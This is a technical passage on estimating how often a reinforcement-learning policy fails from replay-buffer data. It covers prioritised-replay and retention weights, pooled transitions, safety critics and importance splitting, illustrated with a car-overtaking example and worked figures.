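If users will receive text from the inference engine, the target policy is the new model as that engine runs it, including any rule that excludes unlikely tokens. The numerator should therefore also be computed with that engine. Scoring old responses with the training engine would estimate the failure probability of a slightly different policy from the one deployed.

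Sometimes there is no correct probability to store. *RL-PLUS* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model partly on solutions from an outside source whose policy is unknown. It replaces the unknown policy with an equal mixture of the model's own earlier policy and a uniform distribution, then pools this estimate with the earlier policy in the denominator of the importance ratio. This prevents extreme ratios and makes training more stable. A failure probability estimated with these weights would be biased by an unknown amount, because nobody can check how often the outside source would have produced each failing response.

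## Correcting for how the replay buffer keeps and draws data

The policy weights assume that each episode enters the average exactly once, but a replay buffer rarely supplies data that way. Successive policies fill the buffer, and a separate rule determines what the learner trains on and how often. Crashes may therefore be common in the training data because the old policies crashed often, because the rule draws crashes more often, or both. Each cause needs its own correction.

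*Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes choosing which experiences to store from choosing which to replay. Its method changes only which experiences the learner replays.

### Prioritised replay and its weights

The simplest rule gives each of the N stored items the same chance, 1/N. Prioritised experience replay draws some items more often, usually those with a large temporal-difference error. This is the gap between the learner's prediction of future reward before a step and its revised prediction after it. Each item i gets a priority gᵢ, typically the size of its error plus a small constant, and the chance of drawing it is

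P(i) = gᵢ^α / (g₁^α + … + g_N^α).

With α = 0 the draws are uniform, and a larger α concentrates them on the high priorities. The small constant keeps every item's chance above zero. To offset the uneven draws, the learner multiplies each update by a weight

uᵢ = (1/(N · P(i)))^β.

Full compensation requires β = 1. In their Atari experiments, Schaul and colleagues started β at 0.4 for this version of the method and raised it steadily to 1 by the end of training.

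With β = 1, and for a buffer whose contents are fixed, the mean of the corrected failure indicator over repeated draws is

Σ P(i) · [1/(N · P(i))] · Yᵢ = (Y₁ + … + Y_N) / N.

The right-hand side is the buffer's failure rate. The calculation uses no policy's action probabilities, so these weights cannot turn an old policy's failure rate into a new one's. *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* (2026) likewise describes them as correcting toward uniform replay. Uniform replay still reflects the old policies that filled the buffer.

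In the overtaking example, the buffer holds 10,000 episodes from the old policy, 100 of which end in a crash. Suppose the learner draws whole episodes, with α = 1, and gives each crash 99 times the priority of a safe episode. The 100 crashes then have the same total priority as the 9,900 safe episodes, so half of the draws are crashes. The chance of drawing a given crash is 0.5/100 = 0.005, and its weight is 1/(10,000 × 0.005) = 0.02. The corrected crash rate is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, which is the old policy's risk. To get the new policy's risk of 0.0001, the learner must also multiply by the policy weight of 0.01.

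The two weights multiply. The expected value of uᵢwᵢYᵢ over draws is (w₁Y₁ + … + w_NY_N)/N, the plain importance-weighted estimate, so the draws add no bias. The priorities may depend on anything in the buffer, including whether an episode crashed, because the calculation treats the contents as fixed. They may also be out of date, as long as P(i) is the probability the program actually used. One version of Schaul and colleagues' method ranks the items, divides the ranking into blocks and draws uniformly within each block. An exact correction then needs the block's probability, because the formula would give different values to items in the same block, which are equally likely to be drawn.

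*Video-FLAIR* (2026), which trains a model to reason about video, uses both kinds of adjustment. It prioritizes examples the model answered wrongly, and it separately applies clipped policy ratios because the policy has changed since it generated the replayed answers.

Partial correction leaves a large error. With β = 0.4, each crash has weight 0.02^0.4, or about 0.21, and the estimated crash rate before any normalisation is about 0.10, ten times the buffer's own rate. The error would remain after applying the policy weight, giving an estimated risk of about 0.001 for the new policy.

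Even when β = 1, the estimate can be distorted because training code usually divides all the weights by the largest one so that none exceeds 1, a practice Ma and colleagues also describe. In the example, the largest weight is 1.98, for the safe episodes. Dividing by it lowers the weight of a crash to about 0.0101 and the estimated rate to about 0.005, half the correct value. In training, this only makes the updates smaller. For a risk estimate, the analyst should either skip the division or divide by the sum of the weights, which cancels the constant.

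Repeated draws also make the data look more plentiful than they are. A million draws from this buffer would reproduce its crash rate to within about 0.1%, but that rate is estimated from 100 crashes and has a relative error of 10%. If the whole buffer is available, an analyst can avoid the problem by adding up the stored episodes instead of sampling from them.

### Drawing single transitions

Prioritised replay usually draws single transitions, but a failure belongs to a whole trajectory. Suppose the buffer holds 9,900 safe episodes of 50 steps each and 100 episodes that crash after 10 steps. It then contains 495,000 transitions from safe episodes and 1,000 from crashed ones. Fully correcting the draws restores the uniform distribution over these 496,000 transitions, of which only 0.2% come from crashed episodes. This is a fifth of the 1% crash rate per episode, because crashed episodes are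 shorter. Counting only the steps at which a crash occurs gives about 0.02%, the crash rate per step.

An analyst can recover the rate per episode using only final transitions, since each episode has exactly one. Dividing the corrected weight of the crash endings by the corrected weight of all endings gives 100/10,000 = 0.01. This calculation requires the log to mark where every episode ended, including those that ran out of time.

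The policy weight is harder to recover because it is a product of action ratios over the episode, and the final transition contains only one of them. If the car pulls out at step 4 and crashes at step 10, the action on which the two policies differ is in a different record from the crash. Each transition therefore needs an episode number, and the buffer must keep every step of a failing episode up to the failure. Using the ratio of how often the target policy visits each state to how often that state appears in the buffer avoids the full product, but this ratio must be estimated.

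Isolated transitions can also cause trouble in training, which Panahi, Ashrafi and Du (2026), in *Endpoint Replay*, trace to how learners update their predictions. The learner adjusts its value estimate for one state using its estimate for the next. If the buffer has discarded the transition that starts from the next state, nothing corrects that second estimate. In one experiment, they reduced 1,000 transitions to about 100 in two ways. The estimates diverged when they kept isolated single steps but were accurate when they kept a chain of ten-step summaries, each beginning where the last one ended.

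Their method keeps such chains and matched the performance of standard large buffers with 10 to 50 times less storage. A ten-step summary records the first action, the total reward, and the state and action ten steps later. It drops the nine actions in between, which are needed to compute a policy weight and could easily include the car's overtaking.

### What the buffer deletes

When a buffer deletes whole episodes by age, whether an episode remains depends on when it happened, not on its outcome. If the target policy π is fixed in advance, each remaining term wᵢYᵢ therefore still has mean p(π), and the average of these terms is unbiased. If capacity is measured in transitions, the number of complete episodes in the buffer depends slightly on their lengths, which may be related to failure. This hardly matters when the buffer holds thousands of episodes.

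Deleting episodes by age can still make the estimate less precise. If 10,000 episodes from the new policy replace all the old ones, the estimate is based on about one expected crash instead of the 100 reweighted ones, and its relative error rises from 10% to 100%.

Reservoir sampling gives every episode so far the same chance of remaining in the buffer. After 10,000 old and 10,000 new episodes, a reservoir of 1,000 contains about five crashes, and its raw crash rate averages 0.00505, the average risk over training. A buffer that keeps only the most recent 1,000 episodes would contain 0.1 crashes on average. Neither rule depends on outcomes, so neither distorts the policy-weighted estimate.

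Keeping failures longer than other episodes distorts the buffer's crash rate. Suppose the system keeps every failure and a random 10% of the other episodes. Of the 10,000 old episodes, the buffer retains all 100 crashes and about 990 safe episodes, so its crash rate is 100/1,090, or about 9.2%, instead of 1%. The prioritised-replay weights would only recover this 9.2%, because they don't account for the episodes that the system discarded.

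The remedy is to divide each retained episode by the probability that the system would keep it. Survey statisticians use the same idea, called inverse-probability weighting, when they interview some groups more often than others. If qᵢ is the retention probability of episode i, and n is the number of episodes run, the estimate is

p̂ = (sum of wᵢYᵢ/qᵢ over the retained episodes) / n.

The system keeps each failure with probability qᵢ, and a kept failure contributes wᵢ/qᵢ. Its expected contribution is therefore wᵢ, the same as if the system had kept everything. In the example, each retained crash counts once and each retained safe episode counts ten times, which gives 100/(100 + 9,900) = 0.01 before the policy weight. If the system counted the episodes as it ran them, the analyst can divide by n = 10,000. Estimating n from the retained safe episodes instead adds a random error of about 3%.

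The table follows the full correction when the learner draws from this smaller buffer and half of its draws are crashes.

| Stage | Crash rate | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw draws | 0.5 | The training batches |
| After correcting the draws | 0.092 | The episodes in the buffer |
| After correcting the deletions | 0.01 | The old policy |
| After the policy weight | 0.0001 | The new policy |

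Every failure's retention probability must be known and above zero. If the system reviews its contents repeatedly, this probability is the product of the failure's chances of surviving each review. A failure that has survived three reviews, each with a 50% chance of deletion, has a retention probability of 0.125. Schaul and colleagues suggest that a system could also use priorities to choose what to erase. If it always erases the item with the lowest priority, an item's survival depends on the whole course of training, and nobody can work out its retention probability afterwards.

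*Video-FLAIR* keeps only the highest-priority entry so far for each prompt. Suppose a model attempts each prompt 100 times and answers wrongly 1% of the time, and that wrong answers always have higher priority than correct ones. About 63% of the stored entries would then be wrong answers, because that is the chance of at least one error in 100 attempts.

These problems largely disappear if the system never deletes a failure and keeps a count of all episodes. Safe episodes contribute zero to the plain estimate, so it needs only the 100 crashes and the total of 10,000 episodes. Self-normalised weights also require the safe episodes. Pooled weights require the probability of each failure under every past policy, so the system must save old checkpoints even after deleting their episodes.

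### Separate buffers for failures and successes

Many systems store failures in a separate buffer. In *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, 2019), simulated cars learn to make a rule-based driving program fail. After each episode, the system moves all of that episode's transitions to one of two buffers, depending on whether the program failed. Each training batch then takes a chosen share from each buffer. Wachi introduced the split because the program seldom failed, so successes would otherwise have dominated training. The failure rate describes the program among cars that are learning to make it fail. Estimating its risk in ordinary traffic would require weights for those cars' behaviour.

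In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) split the buffer to stop a network from forgetting past catastrophes. Their system also replaces an action when it predicts danger. The logging policy is therefore the learner combined with this safety mechanism, so a policy weight based on the learner's probabilities alone would be wrong.

Recent work uses the same basic design with different rules for the shares. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) sets the proportion of collision transitions in each batch, so that collisions inform the value estimates without dominating them. *Zero-Shot, Safe and Time-Efficient UAV Navigation via Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2026) adjusts the shares to the number of transitions available in each pool. For a batch of 256 with a target of half successes, its method would draw 128 transitions from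 each pool. If the failure pool held only 40, it would draw all 40 and fill the rest of the batch with successes. The draw probabilities change as the pools grow, so a correction must use the probabilities at the time of each draw.

This drone system also has a temporary pool for the current episode, and any transitions that overflow it go into the success pool. If a failing episode is long enough, its early steps end up among the successes, so a record of how each episode ended is more reliable than the pool's name.

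Robots that seldom succeed need the opposite emphasis, with successes drawn more often. Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, teach a robot a new task from as little as one demonstration. Early in training, only 2–5% of its attempts may succeed. They keep one buffer of all trajectories and another of successes only, and performance fell when they removed this balancing. A successful episode is in both buffers, so its draw probability must include the chance of drawing it from each. For example, if 3% of attempts succeed and a fifth of each batch comes from the success buffer, successes make up 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 22.4% of the batch. Both buffers also start with the human demonstrations, which must be excluded when calculating the robot's failure rate.

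Keeping failures and safe episodes in separate buffers of fixed size can completely hide the failure rate. Suppose one buffer holds the latest 100 crashes and the other the latest 9,900 safe episodes. Once both are full, crashes make up 1% of the contents whatever the policy. If the new driving policy crashed about 100 times in a million episodes, its crash rate would be about 0.0001, but the fraction of crashes in the buffers would still be 0.01. A running count of episodes and failures would reveal the difference.

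The chosen share also affects any network that learns to predict danger from these batches. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains a safety critic, a learned function that predicts later failure, on a fixed ratio of safe and unsafe transitions, and argues that replaying old failures helps to keep the critic's probabilities accurate as training data become safer. Replay may well help the critic to recognise old dangers, but a fixed ratio also shifts its probabilities unless the training corrects for it. Suppose 1% of all stored transitions lead to a violation but half of each batch does. In a state where the true chance is 1%, an uncorrected critic would learn to predict about 50%. That error might be acceptable in a cautious filter, but not in an estimate of risk.

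### Why training may do better without the correction

In *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores*, Saxena and Scheinker (2026) deliberately leave out the correction. They score each transition by its statistical leverage, which measures how far it lies from the rest of the buffer. The score uses no rewards or failure labels. Each batch mixes uniform draws with draws that favour high-scoring transitions.

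They tested the idea on a simulated grid with two rooms, where 95% of the 40,000 stored transitions came from the main room and 5% from a corridor and annex. After training with uniform draws, the agent reached the goal from 88% of starting points in the rare region. Drawing half of each batch by leverage raised this to 94%, and a variant that drew evenly from the most unusual tenth of the transitions raised it to 98%. Ordinary prioritised replay gave 89%. However, with the variant, the errors in the agent's value estimates for the main room nearly doubled.

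In a second test, a simulated robot arm had to push an object around an obstacle. This task supplied about 7% of the stored transitions. Scoring single transitions did not help much, because the unusual feature was the position of the goal relative to the object and the obstacle over many steps. Scoring windows of 24 steps raised the task's share of each batch to 22% and the success rate from 49% to 69%. A version that was given the rare episodes in advance and drew half of each batch from them reached a success rate of 74%.

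Saxena and Scheinker report that full importance correction cancels the method exactly, so that training matches uniform sampling. Replacing the failure indicator with the training update in the formula for the mean of corrected draws shows why the average update is the same as under uniform draws. The updates can still vary differently around that average, and Saxena and Scheinker's main results do not include a fully corrected run for comparison. Schaul and colleagues tested fully corrected prioritised replay on a few Atari games and found that it was still better than uniform replay on average, although it learned more slowly at first than the uncorrected version. The correction therefore removes the change in what the learner is optimising, but it need not remove every benefit of choosing the draws.

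Training can benefit from the uncorrected draws because the best action in the annex does not depend on how often the agent goes there. A small network trained mostly on the main room may neglect the annex, and showing it more of the rare data can fix this. A risk estimate, however, is meant to measure how often the rare event happens. Schaul and colleagues suggest that a small bias can be ignored during training, since the policy and its data are changing anyway. Their starting value of β = 0.4 may be harmless for training, but in the overtaking example it makes the estimated crash risk ten times too high.

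## Estimating risk from pooled transitions

Weights for whole trajectories vary widely in long episodes because each weight is the product of a ratio for every step. An analyst can avoid this product by splitting the old episodes into individual steps. The environment alone determines where an action leads from a given state, so a step recorded under one policy is also evidence about what would happen under any other policy that might take it. The analyst pools the recorded steps from all policies, estimates where each action leads from each state, and uses these estimates to calculate how often the target policy would fail.

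### The recursion for failure

As before, V(s) is the target policy's probability of failing from state s, and V(s, a) is the same probability after action a. They satisfy

V(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) and V(s) = Σ π(a | s) · V(s, a),

where the sum for V(s, a) runs over next states and the sum for V(s) runs over actions. V is 1 once the episode has failed and 0 once it has ended safely. If episodes stop at a time limit, the state must include the time left. Averaging V over the starting states gives p(π).

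The plug-in estimate replaces each unknown P(s′ | s, a) with a frequency from the log. The frequency is the number of times action a in state s led to s′, divided by the number of times the learner took action a in state s. The analyst then solves the equations with these frequencies. The calculation doesn't use the old policies' action probabilities, so the log need not contain them.

Temporal-difference learning solves the same equations through small corrections. After each recorded transition from s to s′ under action a, it makes the update

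V(s, a) ← V(s, a) + η · [V(s′) − V(s, a)],

where η is a step size and V(s′) averages over the actions that the target policy would take in s′. Suppose the current estimate for a skidding car is 0.01 and η = 0.1. A crash raises the estimate to 0.109, and a safe recovery lowers it to 0.009. If 1% of skids end in a crash, these changes cancel on average. But with η fixed at 0.1, the estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.023, more than twice the probability itself. If the learner keeps a separate value for each state and action, repeated passes through the log with a steadily shrinking η settle on the plug-in estimate.

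If the replay buffer draws some state-action pairs more often than others, the plug-in frequencies don't change, because each is a fraction of the visits to a single pair. But if the buffer draws or keeps crashes more often than safe recoveries from the same pair, the frequencies are wrong and need the corrections for prioritised replay and deletion.

### Joining parts of different episodes

Suppose the target policy has skidded ten times in 1,000 episodes and never crashed. Earlier policies skidded 1,000 times, and 10 of those skids ended in a crash. If all the policies handle a skid the same way, the plug-in estimate of the target policy's crash probability per episode is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Its relative error is about 46%, and the ten skids and ten crashes contribute roughly equally to it. Counting crashes in 1,000 target episodes would give a relative error of about 316%.

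This works even if the earlier policies entered their skids through manoeuvres that the target never makes. Those trajectories would have zero weight if each were weighted as a whole, but their transitions after the skid are still useful. The support condition therefore applies to state-action pairs. The log must contain every pair through which the target can reach a failure, but it need not contain any complete failing trajectory of the target.

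The calculation treats all skids as interchangeable, which is wrong if the recorded state omits something that affects the outcome, such as speed. Suppose 950 of the earlier skids were slow and never led to a crash, while 50 were fast and led to all ten crashes. If the target policy skids only at high speed, its true risk is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, twenty times the estimate. If it skids only at low speed, its true risk is zero. More data of the same kind would not reveal either error.

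Recording the speed corrects the estimate but leaves only 50 relevant skids. Each further detail recorded divides the data again, until many states have no visits. Whole-trajectory weights avoid this problem because the dynamics cancel even when they depend on an unrecorded speed.

### Data from a learner that adapts

Plug-in frequencies can be biased when the learner reacts to outcomes. Suppose a shortcut ends in a crash with probability 0.01, and the learner takes it a second time only if the first attempt was safe. If the first attempt crashes, the observed crash rate is 1. Otherwise there are two attempts, and the observed rate averages 0.005. The overall average is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.01495, about 50% too high. The bias arises because the plug-in frequency divides by the number of attempts, which depends on the outcomes. The plain trajectory-weighted estimate avoids it by dividing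 by a number of episodes fixed in advance.

Madhow and colleagues analyse how large such errors can be. They use the plug-in estimate for a finite number of states and actions, with separate frequencies for each time step. Their analysis covers general rewards, but the expected total reward is the probability of failure when the step that fails has a reward of 1 and every other step has a reward of 0.

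For a pair that never appears in the log, they set the estimated reward and all the next-state probabilities to zero. The calculation then drops the probability that the target policy reaches such a pair, which biases the estimated risk downwards. Suppose the target policy takes an unlit road in 1% of episodes, with a 10% chance of a crash there, and no earlier policy took it. If the risk from all other roads is 0.0001, the true risk is 0.0011, but the estimate would be about 0.0001. Setting V to 1 for unseen pairs gives 0.0101 instead. If the frequencies for all other pairs are accurate, the true risk must lie between the two estimates.

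For pairs that do appear, the proof uses an imaginary tape for each combination of time step, state and action. Each tape holds independent draws of the next state, all made before training begins. Each time the learner reaches a combination, it reads the next entry on that tape. The learner's past can affect how many entries it reads, but not their values, so standard error bounds apply to any fixed number of entries. Proving the bound for every possible number at once covers however many the learner reads, and adds only a factor of n, the number of episodes, inside a logarithm.

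For a target policy fixed in advance, the main term of the resulting bound is, up to logarithmic factors,

Σ d(h, s, a) · √(Var[V(s′)] / n(h, s, a)),

where the sum runs over all time steps h, states and actions. Here d is the probability that the target visits the combination, n(h, s, a) is the number of visits in the log, and the variance measures how much the outcome of that step changes the chance of failure. The skids contribute 0.01 × √(0.0099/1,000), or about 0.00003, which is roughly 31% of the estimated risk. The formula also indicates where more data would help most: in situations that the target often enters and whose outcome is decisive.

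The complete bound is much less useful for rare failures because it has a second term that doesn't shrink as failures become rarer. This term is proportional to H³S/m, where H is the number of steps, S is the number of states, and m is a minimum number of visits that every combination must reach with high probability. The term shrinks as the log grows, but with 100 states and m = 1,000 it would be 0.1, a thousand times the car's risk, even without the factor H³.

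Their uniform bound, which holds for all policies at once, replaces the variance with a multiple of the number of states. With 100 states, the skids alone would add at least 0.003 to the bound, about thirty times the risk.

Madhow and colleagues also show that estimates can fail even when coverage is adequate on average. In their example, a car starts on one of two roads with equal probability and then turns left or right. If the first episode starts on one particular road, the logging policy turns left in every later episode. Otherwise it alternates between left and right. The target policy always turns right. In half of all runs, the log contains no right turns, so it is the same whether right turns always fail or never do. They prove that, for any estimator, there is a case of this kind where the error exceeds 1/2 with probability above 1/4. An analyst therefore has to check the visit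 counts in the actual log, not the counts expected from the training procedure.

Their simulations compared adaptive data with "shadow" data, made by running each of the learner's successive policies once more, independently. The environment had two states, two actions and five steps, and they ran the 1,000-episode training process 10,000 times. The errors were about the same size for both kinds of data. There was weak evidence that the adaptive data led to underestimates of reward, especially for poor target policies, but the confidence intervals included zero. If failure means low reward, underestimating reward amounts to overestimating risk, as with the short cut.

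Another remedy is to collect shadow data. Engineers run every training policy twice and let the learner see only one of the two episodes, so the unseen episodes are independent given the policies. This doubles the amount of data they must collect. For treatment effects, *Off-policy estimation with adaptively collected data* (2024) also studies errors at finite sample sizes, whereas most earlier work on adaptive data established only large-sample normality.

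### Why short pieces can be enough

Suppose a failure requires four stages in succession, each with probability 0.1, so its probability is 0.0001. Observing each stage 1,000 times takes 4,000 transitions and gives a relative error of about 19% for the product. Counting complete failures would need about 270,000 episodes for the same accuracy.

Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, prove a general result of this kind for a fixed policy and a finite number of states. They study least-squares temporal-difference learning, which solves the equations directly from short trajectories. The data that counting needs for a given relative error can grow exponentially with the number of states n, but their method needs at most an amount proportional to n³. The proof makes three assumptions:

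- Every state is a reasonably common starting point for the short trajectories, with probability at least a constant divided by n.
- A path of fairly likely transitions connects any state to any other, and the minimum probability of these transitions does not shrink as n grows.
- Long jumps between distant states are very unlikely.

A tyre burst that happens without warning once in 10,000 episodes violates the assumption that transitions are fairly likely. The probability of the burst cannot be written as a product of larger probabilities, so pooling only helps by adding more episodes in which a tyre might burst.

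The assumption about starting points is also easy to violate. Cheng and Weare tested a random walk between three regions that it seldom leaves. The error grew more slowly than n³ when the short trajectories started evenly across the states, but exponentially when they started where the walk naturally spends its time. With 80 states, the equations usually had no usable solution even after 5.12 million sampled transitions. A buffer filled by a competent policy resembles this natural distribution, with many ordinary states and few dangerous ones. Old data from weaker policies can help supply more dangerous states.

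The theorem does not cover ordinary temporal-difference learning, which updates its estimates one transition at a time. Cheng and Weare expect it to converge very slowly when the event takes a long time to occur.

### Ratios of state visits

An analyst can also reweight each failing transition by how often the target policy would take that action in that state, instead of solving for V. Let d(s, a) be the expected number of times per episode that the target policy takes action a in state s, and let q(s, a) be the average number for the policies that filled the log. The weight is w(s, a) = d(s, a)/q(s, a). Each failing episode contains exactly one failing transition, so the analyst can estimate the failure probability by summing the weights of the failing transitions and dividing by the number of logged episodes.

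If the 1,000 earlier skids came from 10,000 episodes, the old policies skidded in 10% of episodes, while the target skids in 1%. Each of the ten crashes then has weight 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, and the estimate is 10 × 0.1/10,000 = 0.0001, the same as the plug-in estimate. This method is called marginal importance sampling. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) gives the method's support condition as q > 0 wherever d > 0, and warns that estimates are imprecise when the target often visits pairs that the logging policies rarely visited.

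The analyst rarely knows this ratio. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling*, train a neural network to estimate such a ratio for a queueing system in which jobs pass through two servers in turn. The rare event is that many jobs are in the system at once. They simulate a busier system and reweight its states to match the original. They train the network to satisfy a balance condition, which requires the reweighted flow into each state to equal that state's weight. They compare the network's estimates with path-based weights and with the exact ratio, which is known for this simple system. The table gives relative errors from 500 repetitions, with ranges across three choices of the busier system.

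| Rare event | True probability | Path-based weights | Learned ratio | Exact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or more jobs | 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 57.3% | 19.1–32.5% | 14.5–16.8% |
| 18 or more jobs | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 185.9% | 22.7–31.1% | 15.8–19.5% |
| 20 or more jobs | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | 324.1% | 45.3–46.7% | 17.1–25.9% |

These are large gains, but the setting is favourable. Zhao and Chen know the transition probabilities of both systems, choose the busier system themselves and keep it fixed during each simulation. They have not yet proved a bound on the variance. Training also depended on the test functions used to check the balance condition, and the network did not learn the correct ratio unless a linear test function was included. They could detect this failure because they already knew the correct ratio, but an analyst with a replay buffer does not know it.

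In *Experience Replay with Likelihood-free Importance Weights*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2020) estimate a visit ratio from replay data alone. They keep a small buffer of very recent experience and a large one of older experience, and train a network to estimate how much more common each state-action pair is in the small buffer. The learner uses these ratios to emphasise transitions that resemble its current behaviour. This sped up training on most of their simulated robot tasks.

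The small buffer is a weak reference for estimating risk. Its transitions come from several recent policies, and if none of them are skids, the network has to extrapolate the ratio for skids. Sinha and colleagues also raise the ratios to a power 1/T to stabilise them. With T = 2, a correct weight of 0.01 would become 0.1 before normalisation.

### What safety critics estimate

When there are too many states for a table, a neural network can serve as the safety critic and learn V(s, a) from replayed transitions. Learners generally use the critic to reject dangerous actions. Averaging its output over starting states and the target's first actions gives an estimate of p(π), though several features of training can make that estimate wrong.

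One is discounting. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) multiply the predicted risk by a factor slightly below 1 at each step, which limits how far back a failure raises the predicted risk. With a factor of 0.99, a state that is certain to lead to a crash in 100 steps gets a predicted risk of 0.37 instead of 1. If every crash came 100 steps after the start, even a perfectly trained critic's average at the start would be 63% too low.

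The critic may also estimate the risk of the wrong policy. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that data from all past policies can make even a cautious action look unsafe, because reckless actions followed it early in training. They therefore train the critic on episodes in which the current policy acts and the critic filters its actions. The critic then estimates the risk of this filtered policy, which changes whenever the critic does. The temporal-difference update above removes the old policies' later actions from the estimate by drawing the next action from the target policy. But a network with limited capacity will still fit the states that are common in the buffer better than those the target policy visits.

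Choosing actions by their predicted risk creates a bias in the opposite direction. Suppose two actions each have a true risk of 0.01, and the critic independently estimates each at 0 or 0.02 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the smaller of the two averages 0.005. A learner that picks the action with the lower estimate will therefore see half its true risk. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, looked for this effect in two standard algorithms. They compared the critics' predictions of future safety costs with averages over 1,000 episodes of the current policy, and found consistent and significant underestimates during training. (A thousand episodes would be far too few to check a failure probability of 0.0001.)

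Because underestimates lead the learner into danger, some researchers deliberately bias their critics towards overestimating risk. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adds a term to the training objective that raises the predicted risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the replay buffer. The two effects cancel for actions that are equally common in both, but actions that the policy is likely to choose and has seldom tried get a higher predicted risk. Before acting, the learner redraws any action whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. This approach reduced catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. To set the threshold, however, the algorithm estimates the overall failure rate by counting failures in the latest batch of episodes rather than by using the critic.

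Other methods add pessimism differently. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) pushes the predicted cost of unsafe or unfamiliar actions above a chosen level. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) trains several critics and uses an upper confidence bound computed from them. These margins may be sensible for choosing actions, but they have no fixed relation to the true risk, so an analyst can't get an unbiased estimate by subtracting them. Ordinary critics are also biased by discounting, imperfect fitting and the selection of actions that look safe.

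### Measured calibration

A critic is calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the cases it rates at 10% risk fail. In *EigenSafe*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) argue that existing learned critics are usually not calibrated because they learn substitutes for probability, such as a safety margin. Their method instead learns how quickly the chance of having stayed safe decays over time. After many steps, this chance shrinks by a nearly constant factor at each step. With a factor of 0.9999, the chance of failing within 1,000 steps is about 10%, but with 0.9998 it is about 18%, so an error of 0.0001 in the factor can nearly double the estimated risk.

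*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) tests predictors that use camera images to forecast whether a simulated vehicle or a balancing pole will remain safe. The predictors were typically overconfident, but adjusting their outputs against observed outcomes consistently reduced the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports a similar gain for language models that predict whether an agent will fail its task. Rescaling the predictions cut the calibration error by 44% for one model and 58% for another, but made little difference for a third that was already close to calibrated. The predictors in both papers learned from labelled outcomes, not by temporal-difference updates on a replay buffer, so these results do not show how well a critic trained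 that way would do.

Expected calibration error is also a poor test for rare failures. If one episode in 10,000 fails, a predictor that always outputs zero has a calibration error of only 0.0001, even though it misses all of the risk.

Developers often test safety critics as filters or alarms instead. In a test with disturbances on flat ground, the critic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* predicted failures about 30 steps ahead on average, compared with 12 for an earlier method. It also flagged safe episodes as unsafe more often, which its developers accept in order to miss fewer failures.

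*SEVI* (2026), a method for training real robots, sets its risk thresholds separately for each task using 50 successful and 50 failed runs. The thresholds range from 0.44 to 0.65. Such a balanced sample can help to choose a threshold, but it can't be used to estimate how common failures are, and neither can a training batch with a fixed share of failures. A critic with the wrong probabilities can still be useful if it ranks states correctly, for instance as the importance function used to choose which runs to copy in importance splitting.

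## Importance splitting for a frozen policy

Reweighting and pooling can only use data recorded under earlier policies. Importance splitting instead starts new runs of the frozen policy from states saved as an episode moved closer to failure, and it needs far fewer runs than counting failures would.

### Fixed levels

An importance function scores each state by how close it is to failure. The engineer chooses such a function and a rising series of levels that ends at failure. For the new driving policy, which has a crash risk of 0.0001, there could be four levels:

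1. The car catches up with a slower vehicle.
2. It moves out towards the centre line.
3. It overtakes with an oncoming car less than 200 metres away.
4. It crashes.

Suppose a tenth of all episodes reach level 1, and a tenth of the runs that reach any level go on to the next. This fits the earlier figures if an oncoming car is near in half of the overtakings and a tenth of those end in a crash. The procedure is then as follows:

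1. Run 1,000 episodes from the start. Stop each one when it reaches level 1 or ends, and save the simulator's complete state for those that reached the level.
2. Draw 1,000 starting points at random from the saved states, with repetition. Continue each run with new random numbers until it reaches level 2 or the episode ends.
3. Do the same from level 2 to level 3, and from level 3 to a crash.
4. Multiply the four fractions of runs that passed.

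If 104, 97, 101 and 95 runs pass, the estimate is 0.104 × 0.097 × 0.101 × 0.095, or about 0.000097. If no run passes one of the stages, the estimate is zero. A car that falls behind the slower vehicle may catch up with it again, so a run that drops back has to continue until its episode ends. Stopping it early would make the estimate too low.

With 1,000 runs and a pass probability of 0.1, the squared relative error of each fraction is 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. If the four fractions were independent, the squared relative error of their product would be 1.009⁴ − 1, or about 0.0365, which gives a relative error of about 19%. Counting crashes in 4,000 complete episodes would give a relative error of about 158%.

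The same arithmetic applied to a failure pieced together from four kinds of pooled transition. But splitting restores the complete state, including the car's speed, so it does not require all skids to be alike.

Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) point out in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms in an Idealized Case* that, for a given number of levels, the variance is smallest when every stage has the same pass probability. If the engineer used only two stages, overtaking (probability 0.002) and then crashing (0.05), with 2,000 runs for each, the relative error would be about 51%. Two stages with probability 0.01 each would give about 32%. Eight equal stages with 500 runs each would give about 19%, no better than four, so extra levels soon stop helping if the total number of runs is fixed.

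### Why the product is unbiased

The stage fractions are not independent, because many runs in the later stages descend from the same few saved states. If those states are unusually dangerous, the later fractions all tend to be high. The product of the fractions is still unbiased.

As before, let V(s) be the probability that the frozen policy fails from state s. Let Fⱼ be the fraction of runs that pass stage j, and let V̄ⱼ be the average of V over the states saved at level j. Define

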